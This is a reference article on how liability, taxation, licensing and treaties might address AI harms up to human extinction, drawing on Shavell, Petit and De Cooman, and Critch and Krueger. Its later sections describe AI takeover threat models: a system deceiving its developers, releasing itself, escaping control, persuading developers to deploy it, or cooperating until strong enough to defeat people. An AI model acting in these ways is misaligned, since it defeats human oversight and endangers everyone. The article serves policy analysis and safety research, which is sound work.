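# Legal and Regulatory Treatment of Existential and Global Externalities from AI

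## What an externality is, and why AI may create large ones

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity imposes on people who had no part in the decision. A factory that discharges waste into a river imposes a cost on the town downstream, and a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard gives the neighbour a benefit. The private cost of an activity is the cost the decision-maker bears, and the social cost is the private cost plus the cost to everyone else. When the social cost is higher, someone who considers only the private cost will do more of the activity than is good for society as a whole. Much of accident and pollution law exists to internalise externalities, which means making actors bear the costs they would otherwise leave to others.

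Artificial intelligence (AI) may impose an unusually wide range of harms on outsiders. Some are ordinary, such as a road injury. Others would affect whole societies, and some researchers include human extinction among them. Lawyers and economists disagree about how far binding law can make developers take such harms into account, and about which kind of law would do so.

A related idea is the public good, which is hard to keep anyone from using and which one person's use does not diminish. Street lighting is a standard example. Much AI safety research is also a public good. If a company publishes a reliable way to detect that a model could help someone build a weapon, its rivals can use the method for free and potential victims benefit, but the company pays the full cost of the research. Left to themselves, companies will probably fund less of this work than the public would want. A lower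 risk of global catastrophe is a global public good, since it protects even countries that contributed nothing to it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how new technologies tend to produce externalities. People anticipate the benefits, which arrive soon and go to identifiable owners, while the harms tend to come late, as a surprise, and fall on the public at large. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, expects AI to generate many of what the lawyer Peter Huber called public risks, which are threats to health or safety that come from central or mass production, spread widely, and are mostly beyond the understanding and control of the people who bear them. Software fits that description closely because a developer ships the same model to millions of users, so a single flaw recurs wherever the model runs.

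### An illustration: the early release

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can release a new model now or hold it back. Early release earns the firm $2bn but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $500bn of harm to outsiders. The firm can pay at most $20bn before it is bankrupt.

| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $2bn | $2bn |
| Loss if the accident happens | $20bn | $500bn |
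| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $0.2bn | $5bn |
| Net result of release | +$1.8bn | −$3bn |

This can happen even if the developer is neither reckless nor dishonest. It may believe the 1% figure and expect to pay out everything it owns if things go wrong. It would still go ahead with the release, because it would never have to pay for $480bn of the possible harm.

The table assumes that nobody but the developer gains from the release. If users and other outsiders gained more than $3bn beyond what they paid, the release would be a net benefit to society. The table also treats a 1% chance of losing $500bn as equivalent to a certain loss of $5bn, but many people would give more weight to a loss from which a country might not recover. Finally, it takes the probability as given, although nobody has a measured probability for the gravest AI risks.

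The law has several ways to close the gap between the two columns. Damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay to those it has harmed. Under strict liability, the defendant pays whenever it caused the harm; under negligence, it pays only if it also took less care than the court's standard required. Courts use negligence for most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). A tax charges the developer in advance for the expected harm, here $5bn, and lets it decide whether to release. A licence makes release unlawful until an authority approves it, and a safety rule sets out what the developer must do before release. An authority that knew the figures above would approve release only if testing brought the risk below 0.4%, the point at which the expected harm equals the gain.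 A ban forbids the activity outright. Treaties are promises between states to apply such rules, so that a developer cannot avoid them by moving. Lawyers call damages ex post, because they apply after the harm, and call taxes, licences, safety rules and bans ex ante, because they apply before it.

### Shavell's four considerations

Economists of law have long asked which of these tools suits which activity. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) reduced the choice between liability and regulation to four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. He was not writing about AI, but these considerations are useful for assessing any proposal about it.

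Liability lets the party that might do the harm decide what precautions to take, which is sensible when that party understands the risk best. It also uses victims' knowledge, because they can come forward when they are harmed. Regulation works better when the state has to search for the harm or its cause. The evidence on AI is mixed. A developer knows far more about its own model than any agency does, which favours liability. But Scherer points out that outsiders may be unable to detect a harmful feature in an AI system, and that an autonomous system may act in ways its designers did not foresee. Victims may also not know they were harmed, as when a flawed model ranks a job applicant last and she never learns that she had grounds to complain.

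**Ability to pay.** An injurer is judgment-proof when it cannot fully pay the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. Let *b* be the benefit of an activity to the injurer, *x* the cost of its precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given those precautions, and *h* the harm. The activity is worthwhile for society when *b* exceeds *x + p(x)h*. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* goes ahead whenever *b* exceeds *x + p(x)y*. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant able to cause billions in losses. Likewise, in the early release, the threat of damages under strict liability would by itself stop the developer only if it had $200bn to lose.

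The injurer then makes two errors. It engages in the activity when it should not, and it takes too little care. Suppose a test costing $150m would halve the developer's risk, to 0.5%. The test saves society $2.5bn in expected harm, but under strict liability it lowers the developer's expected payment only from $200m to $100m, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, if courts treat the test as part of due care, running it frees the developer from liability altogether and saves the full $200m, so the developer runs it. Shavell proved the general result that injurers begin to take efficient care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. But negligence does not correct the first error. After running the test, the developer owes nothing for the remaining risk and releases a model that still costs society $650m on balance.

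One also cannot count on insurance alone to fill the gap. A policy for the full $500bn would cost $5bn at a fair price, and 96% of that premium would cover losses the developer would not otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no cover. For AI, then, the second consideration depends almost entirely on scale, because large developers can pay for most ordinary accidents but no company can pay for a catastrophe of the size in the example.

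Some injurers could pay for the harm they cause but escape suit, because the source of the harm may be hard to trace or a lawsuit may cost each victim more than the victim lost. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize scholars for having conflated this problem with insolvency, which does call for different treatment. If courts catch an injurer one time in five, awarding five times the harm can restore the right incentive, but only if the injurer has enough money to pay. In the early-release case, a one-in-five chance of being caught cuts the developer's expected payment from $200m to $40m, and multiplying the damages would not raise it because only $20bn is available to pay them.

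Scherer's account of how people build AI suggests that those who cause harm may often escape liability. Teams in different places write components without coordinating, and other people then combine them. When the result does harm, the victim has to work out whether the model's developer, the firm that adapted it or the person who used it was at fault.

Liability and regulation differ in administrative cost. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only when harm occurs, whereas an inspectorate costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. He later argued, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), that negligence has an inherent cost advantage for this reason. For AI, the comparison depends largely on whom the rules cover. Supervising a handful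 of companies that train the most capable models would cost little relative to an expected harm in the billions, but licensing every business that uses a chatbot would be expensive.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical private accident, and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for substantial direct regulation. Catastrophic AI risk looks more like the second group, chiefly because the firm responsible may be unable to pay for the harm. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both is generally better than using either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and liability gives firms a weakened incentive to reduce risk. Under regulation alone, a firm that obeys every rule does not pay for the harm that the rules fail to prevent.

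*Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay for a special issue of the Network Law Review, takes the more radical view that this whole way of thinking fails for AI. It argues that taxes, liability and safety rules assume an object with clear boundaries and traceable effects, and that AI, like global warming, is too large and too entangled with everything else to be one. The essay looks instead to rules that people build into the technology itself. But it also concedes that any particular AI system in production is easy to locate, contain and regulate. This weakens its objection considerably, because statutes and lawsuits act on particular systems and firms. The objection is stronger for diffuse effects that no single system produces.

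### The Collingridge dilemma

The four considerations help in choosing a tool but not in deciding when to use it. *The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) explains why that timing is difficult. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily but know too little about its effects to say what they should change. By the time the effects are plain, companies, workers and customers have built their plans around the technology and resist control. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, describes this as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence it.

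Advocates of early AI regulation rely on the second half of the dilemma. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post by a critic of that view, cites John Frank Weaver's call to legislate "early and often" and the bioethicist Wendell Wallach's case for acting "upstream", before a technology is entrenched. Opponents can draw an equally good argument from the first half, since a rule written before a technology's effects are understood may miss the real danger and burden harmless uses.

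History gives some reason to think Collingridge's dilemma is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects the extreme version, in which control always comes too early or too late. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Civil aviation became very safe. Nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma, has killed few people outside Chernobyl, where the article puts the toll at about 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancers. It attributes this record to engineers who built in several layers of protection, and to the small number of sites, which competent organisations ran under close watch.

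This may not carry over well to AI. The largest training runs also take place at a small number of sites, which helps. But the article lists three kinds of risk that societies have managed badly: those with newly discovered causes, those that depend heavily on how people respond to the technology, and those from broad and loosely defined capabilities. AI seems to fit all three. The article also treats late regulation, as with cars, as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage occurs before the rules catch up.

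### From a single accident to extinction

How well liability and regulation work therefore depends on the size and reach of the harm, and harms from AI may vary enormously in both. At the small end, a self-driving car injures a pedestrian. The victim knows what happened, a court can examine the event, and a company can pay compensation.

A larger example is a social media company whose algorithm selects posts that hold users' attention. Some teenagers lose sleep because of it, and it spreads a false rumour that sways voters who have never used the service. Each harm is small or hard to prove, so few people sue, though the total harm may be large.

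Harm may also cross borders. For example, criminals in one country could take a model that a company trained in a second country and use it to shut down hospitals in a third. The patients' own courts and regulators may have no practical power over anyone responsible.

In the most extreme case, developers build an AI system that people cannot stop, and it causes human extinction. No court or plaintiff would remain, so the threat of damages would not deter the developer. The developer's staff would share in the harm because they would die too, but a few thousand people would still be taking a risk on behalf of about eight billion, and of everyone who might have lived later. The legal scholar Nicolas Petit, who proposes matching the law to the type of externality, puts such cases in a separate class from what he calls discrete and systemic externalities.

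People who accept the argument so far still disagree about what to do. They are divided on whether one body of law can cover every scale of harm or each scale needs its own, and on whom the law should hold responsible for a disaster that results from the conduct of many developers, none of whom caused it alone. Some would make developers pay after the fact, others would use taxes, licences or bans beforehand, and a third camp thinks existing law and voluntary restraint will do for now. There is also a factual dispute about whether binding rules have changed what technology companies do, and whether the AI statutes already in force cover catastrophic risk at all. It is unsettled whether national law can govern a harm that starts abroad. Most of these disagreements stem from another, about how much evidence of a danger a legislature should have before it acts, given that the accident could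 happen while it waits.

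## Petit's proposal to match the law to the scale of the harm

Petit (2017), in *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, asked whether a state should write special rules for AI and robots or leave disputes to the ordinary law of property, contract and liability. He answered that it depends on whether the externality is discrete, systemic or existential, and that the law should respond differently to each. He and Jerome De Cooman of the University of Liège later developed the idea more fully in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (Petit and De Cooman, 2020).

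### Four existing models

Petit and De Cooman start with the ways in which lawyers already think about AI. They describe four, and find fault with each.

A lawyer who follows the black letter model asks how existing law applies to an AI system. Patent law, for example, protects an invention only if it would not have been obvious to a person skilled in the field, and it is unclear what that test means once an invention can be obvious to a machine but not to any person. Petit and De Cooman complain that such work is often irrelevant, because lawyers who know little about a technology tend to take their facts from science fiction. Most science fiction written before 2000 had people driving flying cars by now, and reforming the law to match would have produced detailed rules with no use. The model also hardly covers how machines treat people, because existing law mostly concerns how people treat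 machines.

Lawyers who follow the emergent model ask whether AI is so novel that it needs its own branch of law, such as a law of drones. Petit and De Cooman think much of this law would be redundant. They cite Judge Frank Easterbrook, who mocked inventing new law for each new technology as "the law of the horse". If a robot gardener damages something while mowing a lawn, courts don't need a statute on robot gardeners to decide who pays. They also argue that because AI imitates human conduct, rules for AI would largely copy the rules for people. This argument gets weaker as AI systems do more things that no person could do, because the rules for people never had to cover such actions.

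Under the ethical model, developers follow principles such as avoiding harm and being able to explain a system's decisions. Companies can use such principles to delay or replace binding law. They can also move their research to countries with weak standards and export the results. People also disagree about what is ethical. Petit and De Cooman cite the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The answers fell into three broad cultural clusters, and people in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving more people.

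Risk regulation aims to make harm less likely or less severe before it happens. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, for example, proposed five levels of risk, with no special rules at the bottom and a full or partial ban at the top. When nobody can calculate a risk, regulators may turn to the precautionary principle and guard against a catastrophe without waiting for proof. Petit and De Cooman worry that regulators will apply the principle in a panic. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, some countries with little exposure to earthquakes decided to abandon nuclear power and turned to fossil fuels. Petit and De Cooman expect a similar reaction if an AI autopilot crashes an airliner. Governments might ban automated flight even if it is safer than flight by human pilots.

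Petit and De Cooman see drawbacks both in relying on courts and in passing new legislation. Legislation can hold back innovation, go out of date quickly, or serve whoever lobbies for it. They give car insurance as an example of lobbying. As cars come to drive themselves, it makes more sense to hold the manufacturer liable than the driver. But insurers would rather sell policies to millions of drivers than bargain with a handful of manufacturers, so they have reason to lobby to keep driver insurance compulsory. The drawback of relying on courts alone is that investors avoid a product when nobody knows who would be liable for it.

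### Three types of externality

Petit and De Cooman therefore propose a fifth model, which uses courts for small harms and legislation for large ones. Like the German scheme, it adjusts the strength of the law to the severity of the harm, but it gives as much weight to benefits as to harms.

An externality is discrete if it is personal, random, rare or endurable. Any one of these properties is enough. It is personal if it affects individuals, random if anyone is equally likely to experience it, and endurable if it does not drastically change a person's quality of life. In the paper's typical example, a robot gardener mistakes a neighbour's cat for a pest and sprays it with pesticide. If the robot instead rids the garden of pests, that is a positive discrete externality.

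A systemic externality is local, predictable, frequent or unsustainable, and again any one property is enough. Petit and De Cooman use "local", confusingly, for harm or benefit that reaches a sizeable part of the population. By "unsustainable" they mean that the change in people's well-being lasts, as with a durable rise in inequality. Their main example is machines replacing factory workers, and its positive counterpart is the new jobs those machines create.

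Petit uses "existernality" to mean an existential externality, which must be global, improbable, unpredictable and terminal. It is improbable if sensible people usually dismiss it as fiction, and unpredictable if people assess its timing and likelihood badly. It is terminal if it could "extinguish humanity as we know it". Petit and De Cooman follow Michael Gemignani, who wrote about law and robots in 1984, in applying that phrase to acts that would destroy the ethical foundations of society as well as to death. Gemignani asked, for instance, whether the law should forbid a machine that decides guilt or innocence from taking human form.

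| | Discrete externality | Systemic externality | Existernality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | Personal, random, rare *or* endurable | Local, predictable, frequent *or* unsustainable | Global, improbable, unpredictable *and* terminal |
| Negative example | An industrial robot restarts abruptly and kills a worker | Privacy declines across society as data-hungry AI spreads | Autonomous weapons lead to a permanent state of war |
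| Positive example | A delivery drone spots a thief and alerts the police | AI monitoring improves the response to disasters | Time travel, minds copied into computers, exploration of the cosmos |
| Response | Courts apply existing law afterwards | Legislators consider new rules and test them | Legislators act before any experiment |

A government would normally tax or restrict a negative externality and subsidise a positive one. But Petit and De Cooman concede that whether an externality is positive or negative is often subjective. Machines that replace workers, for example, may lower prices and also raise unemployment. One legislator could therefore use the scheme to justify taxing automation and another to justify subsidising it, and the scheme provides no way to settle their dispute.

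### The matching responses

Petit (2016), in *Intelligences artificielles*, the slides for a lecture in Namur, gives an example of how ordinary law handles a small conflict over a robot. A farmer uses a robot to water his crops at night, and a neighbour then opens a hotel next door. Refitting the robot so that guests can sleep would cost €5,000, and double glazing the hotel would cost €10,000. If the hotelier has a right to quiet, the farmer will refit the robot. If the farmer has a right to run it, the hotelier will pay him €5,000 to refit it, since that is cheaper than double glazing. The two reach the cheaper solution either way, and if they cannot bargain, a court can place the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, so no AI statute is necessary. Petit then asks about the robot's programmers and leaves the question open. The question is fair because bargaining gets harder as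 the number of parties grows.

Petit and De Cooman would leave discrete externalities to the courts because they think such externalities are too small to affect society significantly. They also like that different judges try different solutions to similar disputes and that good solutions spread.

Legislators should consider new rules for systemic externalities. These could include a special tax on industries that automate heavily, or a requirement that manufacturers make a system's decisions traceable when it may face a moral dilemma on the road. For positive externalities, the state could subsidise roads built for driverless cars or protect some developers from lawsuits. Petit and De Cooman want governments to estimate the costs and benefits of such rules first, then try them out in limited areas and measure the results. Their model is Japan's *Tokku* zones, where robot makers may test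 their machines on public roads. The 2016 slides add that, depending on the results, the state might regulate or hand the matter back to the courts. Pagallo (2018) also favours legal experiments, to find out which rules people may want for AI robots.

The zones are meant to escape the Collingridge dilemma by letting regulators learn about a technology before it becomes entrenched. They probably work well for a delivery robot, whose accidents happen where the robot is. They would work less well for the systemic externalities that Petit and De Cooman mention most, since effects on wages and privacy may become noticeable only after a technology has spread through the economy. Software is also difficult to keep inside a zone.

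Petit and De Cooman want the law to address existernalities before any experiment takes place. They tentatively prefer international organisations because the harm is global, but these are often deadlocked, so regional bodies such as the European Union might act first. They also want experts to take part in the decision. They say almost nothing about positive existernalities, though a ban that prevents a malign superintelligence might also prevent the medical or scientific advances they list as benefits.

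### Problems with the categories

Petit and De Cooman admit that their classification is imperfect. Their example is a self-driving car that mistakenly runs over and seriously injures a bystander. The accident is personal, random and rare, but they are reluctant to call it discrete because it affects the victim's family and makes the public worry about the technology. They say they cannot call it systemic either, because such accidents are infrequent and do not affect a large part of the population.

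By their own test, though, this accident is clearly a discrete externality, since any one of four properties is enough and it has three. They also list the factory robot that kills a worker as a plain discrete externality, although a death would affect the worker's family at least as much as an injury. They seem to be sorting partly by how much an accident alarms the public, which may be sensible but is not among the properties they list.

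Since one property is enough, many harms belong to both classes. If a faulty AI system cuts off electricity to half a country once in twenty years, the blackout is discrete because it is rare and systemic because it affects much of the population. Likewise, a road accident is random for the victim, but a regulator can predict roughly how many accidents a large fleet will cause in a year. In such cases the scheme points to both the courts and new legislation.

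Sorting harms by scale also doesn't account for whether courts can remedy them. If a flawed model ranks a job applicant last, her loss is personal, so Petit and De Cooman would leave it to the courts. But she won't sue if she never learns what happened. Likewise, a judgment-proof operator could cause one discrete harm after another without paying damages.

Catastrophes short of extinction fit the scheme worst. An epidemic that was started with the help of AI and killed ten million people would not be terminal, so it would not be an existernality and would count as systemic at most. The recommended response to a systemic externality is to experiment, measure and adjust, but nobody can experiment with an epidemic like this, and no company could pay the damages. For legal purposes, it has more in common with extinction than with a gradual loss of privacy.

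The existential class is too narrow in another way, because an externality must have all four properties to belong to it. Petit and De Cooman define improbability by what people believe, and beliefs change. Chesterman (2023) observes that people discussed the threat of uncontrollable AI more widely as large language models such as ChatGPT spread. If sensible people stop dismissing extinction by AI as fiction, it is no longer improbable by that definition and so no longer an existernality. It would also stop being one if researchers learned to predict it. In either case, legislators would have to experiment first, just as the evidence of danger was growing.

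A footnote in the 2020 paper partly deals with this. Petit and De Cooman distinguish distant existernalities, which have all four properties, from imminent ones, which are terminal but no longer unpredictable. They still call the imminent ones existernalities, so a harm does not need all four properties to qualify. It would be simpler to drop improbability and unpredictability from the definition and require only that the harm be global and terminal. Their main argument for acting early, that a needless ban does less harm than an irreversible extinction, applies just as well to a likely extinction as to an unlikely one.

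Harms can also grow from one class into another. A robot gardener that poisons one cat causes a discrete externality, but if the maker has sold the same software to a million households, cats will die across the country and the harm becomes systemic. Petit and De Cooman refer to threshold effects, but they do not say where the threshold lies or who should watch for it. This omission hardly matters for the gardener, because each dead cat is a warning, but a harm might become existential without warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom they cite, describes an AI that cooperates with people until it is strong enough to defeat them. Such a system would do well in a trial zone, and its good record would mislead the legislators who relied on it.

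### What the scheme implies for a frontier model

Petit and De Cooman propose matching the law to the externality that an AI application creates. This suits a robot gardener, which does one job, better than a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), which does many. The same model might give a patient bad medical advice, take work from thousands of translators and help someone design a pathogen. Under the proposal, courts would deal with the medical advice, while legislators would assess the effects on translators and test new rules. The proposal would call for advance legislation on pathogens only if one of them could end humanity.

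*Governing Hyperobjects* raises an objection about untraceable effects. The objection is somewhat persuasive for the translators, who may lose work to a dozen models at once, but not very persuasive for the patient, who can show a court what the model wrote.

A government could apply the scheme to a whole model, based on the gravest externality it might cause. Every frontier model might then come under prior control, even though most of its uses are harmless. Or the government could respond to each use separately and leave the model itself unregulated. But some dangers, such as people losing control of the system, may arise from the model however it is used. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, report that policymakers increasingly want to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its applications, and that legal scholars have so far given them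 little help.

A better version would combine the responses. An authority would check before release whether a model could do terminal harm, legislators would study its effects on jobs and privacy as its use spread, and courts would deal with individual injuries. Petit and De Cooman do not spell this out, but it is compatible with what they write, and it fits Shavell's finding that liability and regulation generally work better together than alone. It comes too late for the first frontier models, which companies released to millions of people before any statute dealt with extreme risks. Under the scheme, law should precede experiment for existernalities, but the experiment has in a sense already begun, and legislators can at best act before companies release the next, more capable models.

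### Who should decide about existernalities

Petit seems to have changed his mind about who should make these decisions. His 2016 slides end with a table that assigns expertise as the method for sporadic externalities (his earlier term for discrete ones) and systemic externalities. For existernalities the method is "choix social", or social choice, and the slides call for collective deliberation in advance. Petit (2017), a November lecture titled *L'IA et sa régulation*, kept the same table. By 2020 the emphasis had moved to experts. Petit and De Cooman recommend "a degree of expert and technocratic input" and suggest that standard-setting organisations such as the ISO could help to form early positions. They argue that people usually fail to anticipate such events and that democracies may react to them with knee-jerk regulation.

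There is a good case for the earlier view. If nobody can run an experiment, experts have no results to report, and much of what remains is deciding how much danger to accept, in return for what, and on whose behalf. Experts have no special claim to settle these questions of values. On the other hand, most voters cannot judge whether a particular model might escape human control. The two views could be reconciled by having experts estimate the danger and a legislature decide how much of it to accept. Petit and De Cooman ask only for some expert input, which is compatible with this division.

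Their choice of standard-setting organisations is harder to defend. Engineers from the companies that would have to follow the standards do much of the work in these organisations, and Petit and De Cooman themselves warn that interest groups capture regulation.

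## Critch and Krueger on extinction risk that no single developer causes

Petit and De Cooman want legislators to act in advance against existernalities, but they do not say whose conduct the rules should govern. The answer depends on how an AI system could destroy humanity and who would build and release it. Critch and Krueger (2020) describe the possibilities in detail in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Andrew Critch was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger at the Université de Montréal. ARCHES is a technical agenda for AI researchers that covers 29 research directions, such as ways to shut AI systems down safely. Critch and Krueger do not argue that extinction is likely. The paper is useful to lawyers mainly because it sorts disasters by what the developers knew and did, which a court or regulator would also ask about.

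### Prepotence and human fragility

Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the effects of agriculture and industry. The change must also be one that no group of people could stop or reverse, even if everyone agreed that they should. Steering the change does not count as stopping it.

A system could be prepotent without being more intelligent than people in every way. It might outperform the world's scientists and engineers at research, persuade nations to give up control of their resources, or copy itself and consume resources faster than people could respond. A virus can similarly kill a far more intelligent host by replicating faster than the host can respond. A statute that covered only AI with human-level general intelligence could therefore miss a system with one dangerous ability.

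Misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, is prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species could not survive. Researchers usually call a system misaligned to the degree that it departs from what people want. Critch and Krueger use human survival as the threshold because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. In a footnote, they leave open which system "brings about" the result if system A builds system B and system B does the harm. A court hearing a claim against the maker of system A would have to decide this.

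Critch and Krueger also count it as a deployment when a system already in use becomes prepotent. A licence that required inspection only before release would miss such a case.

Their human fragility argument explains why a prepotent system would probably be an MPAI unless people worked to prevent it:

1. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation. Machines can operate under the sea, in space and on Mars.
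2. A prepotent system would, by definition, change the Earth on a global scale, and nobody could stop it.
3. Many such changes, if they went on long enough, would remove something that people need. Any particular route to extinction may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one of them occurs is much higher.
4. A prepotent system that nobody had tried to make safe would therefore probably leave the Earth uninhabitable for people, as a planet chosen at random would be.
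5. Coordinated safety work would reduce the risk, but without a rigorous theory of human safety it is hard to know by how much.

To illustrate step 3 with invented figures, if 50 independent routes to extinction each had a 2% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 64%.

Step 4 is the weakest because developers choose systems that seem useful to people, and such a system is presumably less likely than a randomly chosen one to destroy the atmosphere. Critch and Krueger accept that the probability depends on how much effort people put into safety. The argument is a good reason to require anyone who wants to deploy a prepotent system to prove that it is safe, but it does not give the probability of extinction or show that anyone will build such a system. Critch and Krueger also ask why anyone should take the risk when beneficial AI need not be prepotent, which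 would give a legislature a reason to consider a ban.

In 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk because their capabilities and uses were too limited. That judgement does not settle whether the more capable systems developers have released since pose such a risk. Critch and Krueger also warned that safety techniques that work on current systems may fail on more powerful ones and give people a false sense of security.

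### Five ways an MPAI could be deployed

Critch and Krueger classify each case by asking, in order, whether a single team built the system, and whether that team recognised that it was prepotent, recognised that it was misaligned, and agreed to its deployment. The first "no" determines the type, and if every answer is "yes", the deployment was voluntary.

In uncoordinated development, no single team builds the misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI). Suppose Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects online. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm, and Group A's system finds it and uses it to gain the missing ability. Nobody has tried to make the resulting system safe, so by the human fragility argument it is probably an MPAI. Some members of both groups may have seen the danger and carried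 on because their own product still benefited them. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon for local economic gain despite the danger of their combined emissions. They warn of "AI pollution", a build-up of technology that could eventually combine into an MPAI. To prevent it, they call for trusted assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do together.

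In unrecognised prepotence, a single team builds the system but misjudges its power. The team may test it badly before release or lose track of its abilities afterwards. If developers hold back every system that shows a dangerous ability, they may release the ones that hide it. A team that underestimates its system will also have designed its safety measures for a weaker one.

Unrecognised misalignment occurs when the team releases a system for some good purpose, knowing or suspecting that it is prepotent but wrongly believing that people will survive. The system may have deceived them.

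A team that recognises both dangers may still deploy the system involuntarily, by losing control of it. A staff member could release it by mistake, hackers or soldiers could steal it, or the system could release itself. A system that was survivable at release could also become an MPAI later, for example if a war left people less able to cope with its effects.

In voluntary deployment, people deploy the system deliberately, perhaps because they do not care whether humanity survives. A military or terrorist group may also believe it can control the system and use it to threaten its enemies. Critch and Krueger also imagine that someone, perhaps an AI system, could use confusing moral arguments to persuade well-meaning developers to deploy the system.

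### Social conditions that raise the risk

Critch and Krueger describe four social conditions that would make these events more likely, though they do not claim the list is complete. One is a development race, between companies or states, in which teams divert effort from safety to avoid losing to a rival. A rule that binds every competitor helps because teams no longer lose ground by being careful.

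Economic displacement could leave people with little influence over the economy. AI systems might come to run mining, energy and manufacturing companies that trade mainly with one another. If these companies no longer needed human workers or customers, people would lose the bargaining power that trade gives them. The machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent even if no single company was.

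Human enfeeblement is the loss of physical or mental ability through reliance on machines. Decision-makers weakened in this way might mismanage the dangerous technologies that earlier generations left them. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking literacy, attention span and similar measures so that people would notice a decline.

Discussion of the danger could also break down. False alarms could make people stop listening, the subject could become partisan, or researchers could keep findings secret for fear of misuse. People may also fail to take extinction by AI seriously because they associate it with science fiction. Critch and Krueger consider this reaction part of the danger, whereas Petit and De Cooman treat a similar one as a sign that a harm is improbable.

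### Whom the law could reach

Critch and Krueger do not discuss who would be legally liable, so the table below is this reference's own analysis. Nobody could sue after extinction, so the table assumes that a regulator acts beforehand or that a court hears a case about a smaller accident of the same kind.

| Type of deployment | Who could be sued or regulated | Legal tools that could apply |
|---|---|---|
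| Uncoordinated development | Possibly nobody in particular; each contributor may have acted lawfully | Rules that bind all developers at once; official assessment of how public algorithms could combine |
| Unrecognised prepotence | The developer, and whoever operates the system later | Tests before release and monitoring afterwards; negligence if a careful developer would have seen the danger |
| Unrecognised misalignment | The developer | A licence that requires proof of safety; strict liability, because even a careful developer might be deceived |
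| Involuntary deployment | The developer, for poor security; the thief, if police can find one | Security rules; negligence; criminal law |
| Voluntary deployment | Whoever deploys the system | A ban with criminal penalties; court orders to stop |

In four of the five cases, a legislature could identify someone for the law to act against. The law might still fail, because a thief may be abroad and damages would not deter a terrorist.

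### Harm without an identifiable defendant

Uncoordinated development is the hard case, although the two-group example is not the hardest version of it. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In this example, the harm required both Group A's system and Group B's algorithm, so each group is a cause. The victim would have difficulty proving fault, because Group B only published an algorithm and Group A's system was not prepotent when the group deployed it. A legislature could make operators strictly liable for whatever their systems become, which would make Group A the defendant.

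A worse problem arises when, as with carbon emissions, thousands of parties each contribute a little to a disaster, because each can truthfully say that it would have happened anyway. AI's harms are also harder to price than carbon's. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can charge by the tonne. An algorithm may be harmless for years and then become dangerous when someone publishes another that works with it, so nobody could have calculated the right charge in advance.

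Dividing the damages equally would not give each party enough reason to take care. If 100 firms rather than one jointly created the early release's 1% chance of $500bn in harm, each would owe an equal share, which all could afford. The $150m test that halves the risk would reduce expected harm to society by $2.5bn, but it would save the firm that ran it only $25m in expected damages, so no firm would run it alone. If all 100 split the cost, each would pay $1.5m to save $25m, but each would do better still if the other 99 paid. The state could require every firm to contribute, or the firms could make a binding agreement to do so.

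Developers may also be less careful if they expect nobody to be held responsible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility that developers will not expect anyone to go to prison when an automated system breaks the criminal law, and that authorities will struggle to fine organisations for the system's decisions.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a newer version of the two-group problem in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear in a network of less capable agents. For example, four agents might write a financial report that none could write alone: one gathers news, another extracts figures from company filings, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth coordinates the others. If a large network like this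 did harm, tracing who was accountable would be difficult, which they call a "problem of many hands".

Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade only in a controlled market. Each agent would have an unforgeable digital identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity, and a tamper-proof log would record what it did. Before taking on a high-stakes task, the agent would have to post a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found its conduct malicious or negligent. These measures would help a court find the contributors to a harm and collect from them. The court would still have to decide how to divide the blame among a thousand owners whose agents had each behaved acceptably, and the measures would not cover agents that people ran outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is for large future networks rather than present systems.

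However, when many agents cause harm together, they may all have the same owner. If one company ran every agent in a network, a victim who could trace the harm to that network would know whom to sue.

### Critch and Russell's taxonomy

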